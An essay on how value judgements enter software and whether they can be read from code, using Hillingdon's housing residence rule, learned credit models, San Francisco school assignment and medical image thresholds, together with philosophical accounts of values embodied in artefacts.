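# How values get into software, and whether they can be read from its code

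## What it means to look for values in software

Software carries values when judgements about what matters shape how it sorts, scores, ranks or answers. A value is something, such as safety, fairness or profit, that people treat as good or worth protecting and that can count as a reason for a choice. A design choice is value-laden if its makers could not, or did not, settle it on facts alone. Lenders, hospitals, courts and housing offices use programs that rest on such choices, and outsiders often want to know what the choices were. Philosophers disagree about whether a value can belong to a program itself or only to the people who make and use it, but in either case anyone looking for the values has to work out where to look.

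Reading the code is the obvious place to start. How much a reader can learn from it depends on the program, and even a very short program can leave a lot out.

### A rule about ten years

The London borough of Hillingdon allocates social housing, the low-rent homes of councils and non-profit landlords, by sorting applicants into bands. Under the policy that its cabinet approved in December 2016, a household that the council had accepted as homeless generally went into the bottom band, D, if it had lived in the borough for less than ten years without a break. As a program, the rule would take two lines:

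```
if years_of_residence < 10:
    band = "D"
```

Several judgements are visible in the two lines. Length of residence counts as a reason for priority. The threshold is ten years, so a household with nine years and eleven months is treated the same as one that arrived last spring. Greater need can't make up for a shorter stay under these two lines, though the wider policy did provide for a panel to consider cases of hardship.

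The reason for the rule is missing. Hillingdon gave it in its policy document, quoted by the High Court judge Supperstone (2018) in *R (TW, SW and EM) v LB Hillingdon*. Extra priority for ten-year residents would "support stable communities and reward households who have a long-term attachment". The same document listed helping "those most in housing need" among its objectives, and the two aims conflict for a homeless family new to the borough. No fact about housing makes ten the right number of years. Government guidance suggested at least two. In 2013, Hillingdon's officers considered options from five to ten years and estimated that ten would take a further 1,796 households off the register and leave 1,177.

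Other councils have put different judgements into much the same line of code. Hinojosa (2026), in *Malaga raises years of residency requirement for social housing applicants*, reported that Málaga plans to raise its requirement from one year of registered residence to three in order to put locals first. Madrid requires five. Kensington and Chelsea Council's *New Housing Allocation Scheme focuses on fairness and transparency* (2026) describes a scheme that adds points for every year an applicant has waited for a home. A programmer need only change the name of a variable to count years of waiting instead of years of residence, but the software would then reward patience rather than attachment to a place.

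Hillingdon's rule also had an effect that its makers had not looked for. The claimants were Irish Travellers, including a single mother who had been living with relatives on a caravan site when she became homeless. Supperstone thought a ten-year requirement "almost certain" to hit Irish Travellers hard. He found that the council had not considered them, because its assessment of racial impact had dealt only with white residents and black and minority ethnic ones. The Court of Appeal went further the next year, according to *But, it’s a long, long while…* (2019), a post on the housing-law blog Nearly Legal. It declared that the rule indirectly discriminated against both Irish Travellers and non-UK nationals, which was unlawful unless justified, and held that Hillingdon had not yet justified it.

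Yet the rule contains no variable for ethnicity or nationality, so the program would put two applicants who differed only in their passports in the same band. In one of the two cases that reached the Court of Appeal, the lower court judge had reasoned in a similar way. He compared the claimant, Mr Gullu, with an individual newcomer from Yorkshire or France, who would also fall short of ten years, and saw no discrimination. The Court of Appeal held that the comparison had to be between whole groups. That means finding out whether a larger share of non-UK nationals than of UK nationals fails the test, which depends on facts about Hillingdon's population that are not in the two lines.

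### Five routes by which values enter

The ten-year threshold is an example of a criterion, the quantity or rule a program uses to rank one outcome as better than another. A criterion is the easiest of the routes to see, at least when someone has written it down.

Semantics, meaning what people take a variable, label or score to stand for in the world, is harder to spot. "Years of residence" depends on which time is counted, though it looks like a plain fact. Hillingdon counted only time that an applicant had spent in the borough "through their own choice", and it disregarded absences for university and up to three moves away for a job. The paragraph that set out those allowances made none for a family that travels for part of the year. Málaga's proposal would accept three years out of the previous five, so someone who left and came back could still qualify. Two programs could therefore use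 the same variable name but count different people as local.

Values also enter when people interpret a program's output and act on it. Hillingdon's policy described Band C as the lowest band for households with an identified housing need. An officer who saw a "D" on the screen might reasonably assume the household had even less need, when it could be homeless and in Band D only because it was new to the area.

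Training data and feedback matter for programs that learn. Training data are the examples such a program learns from. If a council trained one to imitate its past lettings, the program would also learn the preferences of past housing officers. Feedback means people's reactions to a system's output, such as clicks, ratings or comparisons, when developers use them to train or adjust the system. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) warns that biases can grow when clicks and likes flow back into a model's parameters. People can click only on what the system shows them, so an early bias in what it shows appears in the next batch of data as if it were the users' preference.

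### What people call "the code"

People who ask to see a system's code may mean any of six things. Source code, strictly, is the set of instructions that programmers write, without the settings, data or learned numbers that the instructions use. Settings are quantities that the program looks up when it runs. A tidy programmer would probably write `minimum_years` in the housing rule and keep the number 10 in a separate file, where a housing manager could change it. Anyone who then obtained only the source code would learn that residence counts but not how many years are required, so they couldn't tell Hillingdon's ten years from the government's two.

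In a program that learns, the places to look for values also include the training data and the learned parameters, which are numbers set by training rather than written by a person. Chatbots have written instructions as well. The company that runs one can put a page of ordinary prose before every conversation, telling the model, for example, to keep answers short or avoid medical topics. A reader can understand the page without knowing how to program, but the model may not follow it, and only tests can show how closely it does.

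Design documents, such as policies, specifications, minutes and impact assessments, come last. They aren't part of the running system, but they often contain the reasons behind it. When Supperstone asked Hillingdon's barrister which documents justified a ten-year requirement, the barrister named only two equality assessments, from 2013 and 2016.

### Four questions a reader may ask

Someone looking for values in software may be asking what the program does, what it rewards, why its makers built it that way, or whether that is good. Arguments about software go wrong when someone answers one of these questions and believes they have answered another.

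What a program does is the output it produces for each input. In Hillingdon's rule, for example, an input of eight years produces Band D. This is easy to work out for two lines of code, although mathematicians have proved that no general method can do it for every program. A program rewards whatever it counts in someone's favour. Hillingdon's rule rewards an unbroken stay, which is close to, but not the same as, the "long-term attachment" the council wanted to encourage. Someone who grew up in the borough, spent six years elsewhere looking after a parent and then came home has a strong attachment to the place but, on the face of the rule, would not have the ten years of unbroken residence.

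To learn the makers' reasons, one has to consult the makers. Hillingdon's lettings manager told the court that the cabinet had approved ten years as the best balance between the needs of people on the register and the aims of the policy. The council's barrister added that two-thirds of those who answered a consultation had agreed. This is evidence about intentions, but it came from people defending the rule in a lawsuit.

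The litigation left open whether the rule was good, since even a full justification would have shown only that it was lawful, and many lawful rules are bad. The chief executive of the housing charity Shelter argued that long residence requirements keep many families from ever settling anywhere, which would defeat the aim of stable communities. Supperstone was not persuaded, and accepted that the requirement had a rational connection to the council's aims. Hillingdon lost because it had never weighed the benefit of rewarding long residents against the harm to Travellers. In the Court of Appeal, as Nearly Legal recounts, it also had no evidence of how large the disadvantage to non-UK nationals was, so the judges could not weigh that harm against the rule's benefits.

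### Rules written by hand and rules learned from examples

Somebody at Hillingdon chose the number ten, but when a program learns from examples, a training procedure finds the numbers. People still choose the examples, the outcome the program should predict and the general form of the calculation.

Lending shows the steps well. It is one of the main examples in Dix (1991), in *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques*, a workshop paper by a British computer scientist that came out as a book chapter in 1992. A lender has records of past borrowers, with their salaries, jobs and missed payments, and knows how much it made or lost on each. Training starts from arbitrary weights on those facts, predicts a result for every past borrower, measures how far the predictions miss, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Then it repeats this many times. In one common version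 the aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f(x_i, w)\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the facts about borrower $i$, $y_i$ for the profit or loss on that loan, $w$ for the weights, and $f$ for the calculation that turns facts and weights into a prediction. The lender then applies the finished weights to new applicants.

The most consequential choice in that formula is $y$, the outcome it predicts. Dix pointed out that if the outcome is profit, a slow payer who eventually repays the whole debt with interest may count as a better customer than a prompt one. A lender that wanted to keep people out of lasting debt would have had to record and predict a different outcome.

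Examples can also fit more than one rule. Dix imagined a database in which the user ticks the records she wants and the program guesses the query behind the ticks. If she ticks well-paid people in the accounts department, she may want everyone in accounts who earns over 15,000, or everyone in the company who does. If the only other department on the screen has no well-paid staff, both rules fit every tick but will select different people further down the list. A program that prints its guess as a readable query lets her catch the mistake. Dix thought this would be difficult, if not impossible, with a neural network, which spreads what it has learned over a large number of weights.

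A reader can trace the decisions of some learned programs. In Dix's example, the explanation from a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, might be that an applicant was $200 overdrawn and had a birthday on a Tuesday. This trace is complete but gives no hint of why Tuesdays should matter. Ordinary hand-written software can baffle people too, as Dix conceded, but one can usually follow its logic with some effort. With a neural network, one can usually learn what it does only "at an empirical level", by trying it out.

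Dix cared about this for a political reason. Some British credit companies had been blacklisting addresses, so a person could be refused a loan because a previous occupier had defaulted. The practice caused a public row and drew official condemnation. Dix argued that if a neural network had learned the same pattern from old records, nobody could have attacked it, because nobody would have known it was there. This slightly overstates the case, since an outsider who could compare enough applications and outcomes might have noticed that certain addresses did badly. But the outsider would first have had to suspect that addresses mattered, whereas anyone who read a written blacklist would see the addresses on it.

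Leaving sensitive facts out of the data does not solve the problem. An employer can withhold race and sex from a network that filters job candidates, and the network may still use some other detail that correlates closely with one of them, as years of residence do with being a Traveller. Some people had suggested to Dix that such a network might be right, because sex might really predict performance in some job. Dix replied that British society had decided not to choose employees by sex even where it does predict performance. A network can learn from data how well a feature predicts, but whether to use that feature is a value judgement that no amount of data can settle.

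### From pre-existing bias to slow-start

In 2017 Dix looked back on the chapter as an early paper, "maybe the first", to concentrate on gender and racial bias in black-box algorithms. Later writers took up a classification that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996, which divides bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices. One of their examples was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981, under which a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children. The program followed the law faithfully, and would have kept applying it after a repeal until somebody rewrote the program. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. For example, a housing database with room for only one arrival date per person would lose every earlier stay. Emergent bias appears in use, when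 the people or circumstances around a system are no longer those its designers had in mind.

Bias is a narrower idea than value, since a program can promote safety or thrift without being unfair to anyone. Friedman's work in the 1990s also contributed to value sensitive design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes this as a method for building chosen values into technology through repeated rounds of philosophical, empirical and technical study.

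Dix (2017), in *Where are the values?*, listed a wider range of places where values and assumptions can be found. Some are in the product, whether deep in the code, in the interface (a form that requires a fixed address excludes homeless people), or in the effects on the user. Others are in the work that produces it, such as specialists' attitudes to one another's jobs, the choice of whom to consult early on, and the development process, including programmers' equipment. In 1987 Dix had suggested that developers spend one day a week on a two-year-old, mid-range computer, and by 2017 the advice included a bad network connection.

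The example from deep in the code is slow-start, part of TCP, the protocol that manages much of the internet's traffic. A sender begins slowly and raises its rate until packets of data go missing. It treats the loss as a sign that the channel is full, slows down, and then speeds up again. On a rural line that cuts out for a few seconds at a time, packets go missing even when the channel isn't full, so the sender keeps slowing down for no benefit. Dix traced the design to the Cold War and the US defence research agency DARPA. It suits a network that changes rarely but massively, as it would in a nuclear war.

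Dix cites no source for that history, but the effect on rural users does not depend on it. An engineer who knew how unreliable rural lines are could work out from the protocol that it would work poorly on them. But even reading every instruction would not show the engineer whether the designers had been thinking of nuclear war or crowded university networks, or whether they had considered rural users at all.

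## Whether a program can hold a value at all

If the designers of slow-start did have nuclear war in mind, then survival under attack was one of their values. That doesn't settle whether it is also a value of the protocol, which people who have never heard of DARPA now use to send holiday photographs. Philosophers of technology have given four main answers, which differ on where to look for the values.

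### Only people have values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt holds that values belong to people and show in what people do, and that tools have none. In a 2014 essay whose title echoes the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", he discussed the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to a well-known account that historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses kept the bridges low to shut out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Pitt asked where in a drawing of such a bridge anyone could point to the value Moses supposedly built into it. One could ask the same about Hillingdon's two lines of code, which contain a variable, a number and a letter.

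Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this neutrality thesis. The strong form is that artefacts are merely neutral means to people's ends, and Tollon finds little support for it. The weak form, which comes from Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, allows that technology can affect how we should judge an act. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The bomb makes a great moral difference to the terrorist's act, but one can accept that without supposing that the bomb holds a value.

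Boaz Miller objected in 2020 that artefacts are part of the normative order because of their material properties. Like rules, they help determine what people can and can't do, and they continue to do so long after their builders have died or changed their minds. A low bridge will stop a tall bus regardless of the current highway department's views on buses. Pitt could answer that a fallen tree will also stop the bus, and nobody looks for values in a tree. But somebody chose the bridge's height, and it seems odd to treat that choice as irrelevant to what the bridge is.

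If Pitt is right, source code contains no values, but it is still evidence about the people who wrote it, just as a ransom note is evidence about its writer. A reader of Hillingdon's rule would be gathering clues about the council, and would have to check them against what councillors said and did.

### Values put there by design

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed in 2014 that an artefact can embody a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and the properties they gave it can achieve the value, or contribute to it, under appropriate circumstances. The artefact must also serve the value *because* its designers made it for that. Suppose a council adds a fairness check to its housing software, but the check never runs, and a bug elsewhere happens to make the results fairer. The software was meant to be fair and does produce fairer results, but only by luck, so it doesn't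 embody fairness.

A standard example is the sea dike. Engineers build dikes to protect people from floods, and a sound dike does protect them, so it embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing as a disvalue, because nobody designed it for that. The designers of a badly made pacemaker wanted it to help the patient, but it can't, so it doesn't embody the value they intended.

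The account separates three things that people often confuse. The intended value is the one the designers aimed for. The embodied value is the one they succeeded in building in, so that proper use will bring it about. The realised value is the one that results in practice. The pacemaker has an intended value that it doesn't embody. A good dike embodies safety but doesn't realise it if the operator forgets to close the floodgate and the town floods.

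On this view, someone who reads a program's code, such as the code for slow-start, may be able to tell whether the program could serve a given value, but not whether its designers made it for that purpose.

The intention condition also has awkward results for harms that nobody intended. Hillingdon didn't design its ten-year rule to disadvantage Irish Travellers, so under the design-history account the rule doesn't embody discrimination, whatever the Court of Appeal found about its effects. Van de Poel's later version of the account faces the same difficulty with recommender systems that trap users in narrow circles of opinion. He answers that once designers know about a systematic harm, they have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody the value that would have prevented the harm. This rightly blames the designers, but it will sound evasive to anyone who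 thinks a discriminatory rule is discriminatory from the start.

### Klenk's objections and what can be said in reply

Michael Klenk, in a 2020 article that Tollon discusses at length, argued that the design-history account makes embodied values too hard to know. Nobody can perceive another person's intentions, so we have to infer them, and the artefact is a poor guide because different intentions can lead to the same design. Hillingdon's ten-year line is just what a council would write if it wanted to reward attachment to the borough. It is also what a council would write if it mainly wanted a shorter waiting list. (Researchers have proved a related result about behaviour, which cannot by itself fix the motives behind it.)

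The obvious reply is that designers leave records of their intentions. Software has more of these than most artefacts, since programmers commonly keep a dated history of every change, often with a note explaining why they made it. We also often infer intentions from indirect evidence, as in court, and we don't conclude from occasional mistakes that intentions are unknowable.

Klenk anticipated the appeal to records. Suppose one engineer designs an artefact and writes down what it is for. Another makes an identical copy for a different purpose and writes that down too. Both purposes are well documented, but the records conflict, and the account doesn't specify which of them counts. This happens constantly with software, because programmers copy one another's code.

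Van de Poel's later version provides a basis for an answer, because it treats an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which is a plan for how people should use the structure to reach certain goals. Two identical structures with different use plans can then embody different values, and the engineers in Klenk's story have made two different artefacts. I think this saves the definition but undermines the hope of reading values from code, because if two copies of the same file can embody different values, studying the file cannot tell them apart.

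Klenk's other objection is that embodied values could never change. If the designers' intentions fix an artefact's value, then changing the value would mean changing the past. The artefact could lose its value by ceasing to work, but it could never acquire a new one. Yet people often put old things to new purposes. Defenders can point to redesign, which van de Poel counts as design. Users can also redesign an artefact without touching its structure, if they work out a new use plan and pass it on to others. This reply covers deliberate changes of purpose, but not a rule whose effects drift because the population around it has changed without anyone noticing.

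Tollon also objects that if the designers' intentions matter so much, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, and talk of embodiment adds nothing. But the account also requires the artefact to work. A dike can protect a town for a century after its engineers are dead, which their good intentions alone could not do.

### What a thing makes easy

Klenk's own proposal does not refer to designers. It relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an environment makes possible for a creature. A desk that affords writing to an adult may afford shelter to an animal. Klenk holds that an artefact embodies a value if it affords valuable actions, meaning that it enables them or makes them more likely.

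Affordances depend on who is acting, so the value might seem to lie in the user after all. Klenk replies by comparing affordances to colour. Perhaps being red is just looking red to normal observers in normal circumstances. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red when nobody is looking at it. In the same way, a staircase affords climbing when nobody is on it.

Tollon accepts this but thinks it leaves out too much about the people who use things. A glass of water always affords drinking, but it attracts only someone who is thirsty. He therefore proposes distinguishing affordances that are meaningful because they connect with a person's history and concerns from those that are merely there. A path through a forest is a way out for one walker and the way home for another. He also wants to grade affordances by force, from inviting to demanding. One of his examples is Britain's switch to pension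 schemes that enrol workers unless they opt out. According to the figures he cites, participation among eligible private-sector workers then rose by 37%.

The idea of force suits software well. A form with a consent box already ticked allows the same choices as a form with the box empty, but most people leave the box as they find it. A programmer can see the default setting in the code, but to know how much it matters, the programmer also needs to know about the people using the form, and a hurried commuter may respond differently from a lawyer.

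Defenders of design history object that, without intentions, a bread knife would embody killing and everything else anyone could do with a knife, so artefacts would have far too many values. Grading values by how strongly an artefact encourages each use helps, since a bread knife does little to encourage murder. But Tollon still relies partly on intentions when he says that an AK-47 is more demanding than a small handgun. His reason is that its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun might be only for self-defence.

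### Values made in use

Supporters of the co-production view hold that technology and society shape each other, and that values arise and change in the process. They therefore reject the idea that a value is a fixed thing that somebody can insert into a machine. "AI system" can mean only the computational part (the programs and the machines that run them) or the whole sociotechnical system, which also includes the people and institutions around them. On this view, talk of values makes good sense only for the sociotechnical system.

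In an experiment published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on a social network. They worded it to be neutral between men and women, but fewer women than men saw it. The network sold each view by auction, and advertisers of consumer goods, who pay heavily to reach young women, outbid the job advertisement more often for young women than for men. The bias depended on what other advertisers were willing to pay and was not written into any line of the auction program.

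That is a good reason to look beyond the code, but the code still contained a value judgement, because somebody had decided that price should largely determine who sees a job advertisement. A reader of the auction program could have found that decision and worried about it before anyone ran an experiment.

Critics of embedding also ask whether a program can lose a value when circumstances change but its code does not. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts missiles, and its makers meant it to protect Israeli lives. If attackers find a tactic that gets through, the distinction between embodied and realised values gives a partial answer, since the system may still embody protection but fail to realise it that day. If the tactic works every time, though, the design no longer does what its makers built it to do, and defenders of embodiment must admit that the attackers have removed the value without changing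 the code.

Even value sensitive design has a similar "interactional principle", which holds that "values are not embedded within a technology; rather, they are implicated through engagement". Designers can make a value easier or harder to honour, but whether it is honoured also depends on how people use the technology.

Van de Poel himself has moved some way in this direction. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, argue that the fairness of a program for finding welfare fraud depends partly on the algorithm and partly on whether officials may depart from the program's advice and whether citizens can appeal. They describe values as dynamic, because people use them as guides in difficult situations, and dealing with those situations can change them. This leaves little of the idea Klenk criticised, that a value is fixed at an artefact's origin.

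### School places in San Francisco

The four answers differ on the system that San Francisco's school district, SFUSD, has used since 2011 to assign children to schools. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) compares what the district wanted from the system with what happened. The district's first aim was to reverse racial isolation and stop underserved children from being concentrated in the same schools. It also wanted a transparent process and equal access to opportunities.

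Families rank as many schools as they like, anywhere in the city. Elementary schools give priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas where schools have the lowest test scores. A program combines the rankings and priorities using a variant of a procedure called top trading cycles. The standard procedure links each child to their favourite school with a free seat, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. These links always form at least one loop. Every child in a loop gets the school they are linked to, and the procedure repeats with the remaining children and seats. So if Ana has top priority at the school Ben wants, and Ben has top priority at the one Ana wants, they in effect trade places.

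Economists can prove that under this procedure no family can gain by lying about its preferences, and no child could get a school they like better without another child getting one they like less. But the standard procedure includes no measure of the mix of children in a school. A careful reader could have noticed that it serves families' preferences directly and integration only indirectly, through the priority for underserved areas.

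By 2018 the school board had found that segregation had increased since the system began. Robertson and colleagues examined the applications of 4,594 children who were due to start kindergarten in 2017. Of those with priority for underserved areas, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. Yet the children with priority enrolled in schools where on average 45.0% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2% for other children. The priority seemed to help, since the figure for schools in their own neighbourhoods was 31.6%, but a large gap remained.

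One reason is that families' rankings themselves differed by race and income. A parent without a car told the researchers that a school three blocks uphill was out of reach for a kindergartner with special needs. Others relied on gossip about which schools were good. But the researchers interviewed only 13 parents, few of whom were low-income, Black or Hispanic, so they could not fully explain why the rankings differed.

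The rules a district uses to assign students to schools make a difference of their own. In *School choice in San Francisco*, the economist Roth (2026) reproduces the summary of a study by Lo and colleagues, who modelled families' choices from past applications and then simulated different assignment policies. Several policies reduced segregation, with some loss of choice or predictability. A defender of neutrality could still say that the values belonged to the district and the families, and that the program merely carried out a procedure.

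On the design-history account, the system embodies choice, since its designers wanted families to have it and the procedure provides it. It is harder to say whether the system embodies diversity. The designers wanted that too, and the system might have delivered it if every family had had the same time, transport and information. But San Francisco's inequalities were the conditions the system was supposed to deal with, and a dike that held only in calm weather would not embody safety. The system therefore looks more like the faulty pacemaker than like a technology that embodies diversity but was never used in appropriate circumstances.

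The affordance account explains the parent's complaint better. The form let every family rank every school, but a family without a car could not realistically send a child to a distant one. Tollon's amendment matters because the code shows every family the same list, and the differences in what they can choose come from their circumstances.

The failure of transparency best fits the co-production view. The procedure is explicit and uses chance only to break ties between children with equal priority. Yet parents call it "the lottery", and none of those interviewed felt they clearly understood it. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Some had heard that listing only two schools would improve their chances, but the procedure rules out gaining an advantage that way. A property that economists could prove from the algorithm had little to do with whether parents trusted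 the procedure.

The district has found the system hard to replace. SFUSD (2018) announced a unanimous vote to develop a new one, and in 2020 the board approved a policy that would have limited choice to zones. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap*, the district never put the zones in place, and staff concluded that diversity is hard to change through assignment rules alone. In October 2026 the board voted five to two to guarantee each child a neighbourhood school (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*). A final vote is due in April 2027, and the change would start with the 2028-29 school year.

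The district wrote in its explanation of the plan that a child's school "should not come down to luck". Its main aim in 2011 had been to undo racial isolation, but its first priority was now a predictable place close to home. Years of living with "the lottery" had helped change what families wanted from a fair system, although the program had only ever drawn lots to break ties.

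## A threshold in medical software and a program that reads digits

Few people in San Francisco would deny that assigning school places involves values. Programs that recognise things seem different, because whether a cell is diseased or a handwritten digit is a 7 doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers have used two such programs to ask whether engineers who cared only about correct answers could avoid value judgements altogether.

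### When to call a cell diseased

*Is there an ethics of algorithms?* (Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson, 2011) examines software that analyses medical images, for instance by counting the infected cells in a blood sample. The images are noisy, so the software sometimes marks a healthy cell as infected (a false alarm) or an infected cell as healthy (a miss). Stricter criteria for marking a cell as infected reduce false alarms but increase misses. The paper compares this to counting the tigers that pass a spot in the jungle. A device that counts everything yellow will include bees and bananas, while one that counts only very large yellow things will leave out tiger cubs.

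Kraemer and colleagues propose that an algorithm contains a value judgement if, other things being equal, designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently. By this test, a program that puts words in alphabetical order contains none, because each list has only one correct order. Even a program that prints "Alternative X is the best option" may contain none, if it only works out what follows from goals the user supplied. The cell counter does contain one, because two designers who agree on every fact about cells can still want different software if they disagree about how bad it is to miss an infection.

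Decision theory turns their disagreement into a number. Suppose the software works out a probability $p$ that a cell is diseased and must then either flag the cell or pass it. Let $C_{fa}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a missed case, each counted as the extra harm compared with a correct verdict. A flagged cell is healthy with probability $1-p$, so the average cost of flagging such cells is $(1-p)\,C_{fa}$. The average cost of passing them is $p\,C_{miss}$. Flagging is better when

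$$(1-p)\,C_{fa} < p\,C_{miss}$$

Adding $p\,C_{fa}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

$$\text{flag when}\quad p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a cell is 1/(1+9), or 0.10. Of a hundred cells that each have a 0.10 probability of being diseased, about ten are diseased. Passing them all would cause about ten misses at nine units of harm each, and flagging them all would cause about ninety false alarms at one unit each, so the expected harm is the same either way. A designer who thinks the two errors are equally bad would set the threshold at 0.50. One who fears that false alarms will lead to dangerous operations might set it higher.

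The rule makes the disputable assumption that all these harms fit on one scale and that it is right to add them up. Kraemer and colleagues expect a doctor who puts duty to the individual patient first to accept many false alarms rather than leave a serious disease untreated. A scientist who uses the same software to collect statistics will probably prefer to miss some cases, because a false finding can misdirect the later research that builds on it. Much also depends on the disease. Missing a contagious disease endangers other people, but a false alarm about breast cancer can cause great distress.

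### What the number 0.10 leaves out

Someone who finds the constant 0.10 in the code can try running the formula backwards. For a threshold $t$, the implied ratio is

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{fa}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

which for 0.10 comes to nine. But this works only if the software's score really is a probability. Suppose the developers trained the software on samples in which 10% of cells were diseased, and a clinic now uses it on samples in which 20% are. The odds of disease have risen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. If diseased and healthy cells look the same in both places, the odds for each individual cell rise by that factor too, so a cell with a score of 0.10 now has a probability of 0.20. The implied ratio is 0.80/0.20, or four to one.

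The clinic is therefore treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody has changed the code. To get back to nine to one, it would have to lower the threshold to about 0.047. It could discover the problem by checking how many of the cells that scored around 0.10 turned out to be diseased, but it couldn't get that figure by reading the program.

Even a reader who has the correct ratio learns little about the values behind it. A ratio of nine to one could reflect concern for patients, fear of an epidemic or fear of lawsuits. It's also possible that nobody had a ratio in mind. According to Kraemer and colleagues, software engineers typically choose a threshold that seems reasonable, because they can't derive the right one from first principles.

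Their most detailed example fits the formula less closely. Doctors use magnetic resonance scans to estimate how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat. Blood looks lighter than muscle in these images, so the software counts the pixels above some level of grey, and raising that level shrinks the estimated volume. A grey level isn't a probability, and one can't work out from it how much worse one kind of error is than another without knowing what the doctor is looking for. Raising the level will hide some cases if the doctor is checking for too much blood, and will produce false alarms if the doctor is checking for too little. Programmers reuse components like this in many systems, usually without examining their code, and the specifications don't normally cover which errors a component makes more likely.

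### Could the software just report a probability?

The cell counter raises an old question about whether scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they do. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

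Heather Douglas took up the argument in 2000. She later argued that because scientists have authority and other people act on what they say, they have a duty not to be reckless or negligent about the effects of their mistakes. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, extends both points to software. A program that recognises human shapes is accurate enough if it is right 75% of the time when it only switches on office lights, but not when it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. An engineer told only to make the program accurate would not know when to stop improving it.

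Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, accepting them is not the scientist's job. Scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. For the cell counter, this would mean deleting the threshold and printing the probability beside each cell.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.10 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.10, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Dressel's *Inductive risk* defends a position close to Jeffrey's for an idealised scientist who gives every hypothesis a probability and updates it by a fixed rule. But real advisers have to put their results into a form other people can use, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor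 makes value judgments* argues that they can't do this without value judgements. A laboratory report that sorted cells into "low", "medium" and "high" risk, for example, would need two thresholds instead of one.

As Johnson allows, computers may be better placed than people to follow Jeffrey's advice, because they can calculate a probability for every cell and report it to any number of decimal places. That would remove the last threshold from the cell counter, but not the earlier ones. Before the software can estimate how likely a cell is to be diseased, it has to determine which pixels belong to the cell, and it may do that with a grey level somebody chose because it seemed reasonable. Another drawback is practical. People buy much of this software so that nobody has to consider each case, and a hospital that screens tens of thousands of people a year does not want a doctor to weigh up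 every number.

Kraemer and colleagues recommend a division of labour similar to Jeffrey's. Designers should leave ethical choices to users as far as possible, for example by letting them switch between preferring false positives and preferring false negatives. They want the user to set even the default. If that choice would be too difficult or impractical for users, designers should at least make their assumptions easy to find.

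This puts the decision closer to someone who knows the patient. But a designer still has to decide how far each position of the switch moves the threshold, and the user is a doctor or a scientist, not the patient who bears the consequences. The switch also takes the number out of the source code, as a settings file would with Hillingdon's ten years.

### Why a program that reads digits needs assumptions

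A program that reads handwritten digits seems more likely to be free of values, since nobody disputes the right answers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They used digits from zip codes on letters that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each digit was reduced to a 16 by 16 grid of grey pixels and had a label from 0 to 9. The network had to learn from these examples to label digits it had never seen.

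Like the ticks in Dix's database, the examples fit more than one rule. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be $2^{256}$ possible images, a number with 78 digits, so any training set leaves out almost all of them. A rule that labels every training image correctly and every other image a 4 fits the examples perfectly. To arrive at a more sensible rule, the program needs an assumption that is not in the data, such as that images which look alike usually show the same digit. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and it affects everyone who generalizes from particular cases.

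Johnson uses this to argue that programs that learn cannot be free of values, even in principle. She sets aside biased data and profit-seeking employers and imagines an engineer with superhuman resistance to worldly pressures, who must still choose assumptions. Defenders of value-free science have traditionally replied that some values are acceptable because they serve truth. Thomas Kuhn's list includes accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values, as opposed to non-epistemic ones such as fairness, profit or saving time. On this view, an engineer who chose assumptions using only epistemic values would be value-free in the sense that matters.

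Johnson doubts that anyone can keep the two kinds apart, and draws two arguments from the philosopher Helen Longino. One, which she calls the justification argument, concerns how people choose between rival virtues. Scientists who value consistency want new theories to agree with accepted ones, but some feminist philosophers value novelty, because accepted theories have often ignored women or helped to keep them down. Anyone who prefers one virtue to the other needs a reason, and Longino thinks that reason will include a view about whether the existing order deserves support. Similarly, an engineer who chooses a simple model over a flexible one will eventually have to say what the program is for and who will use it.

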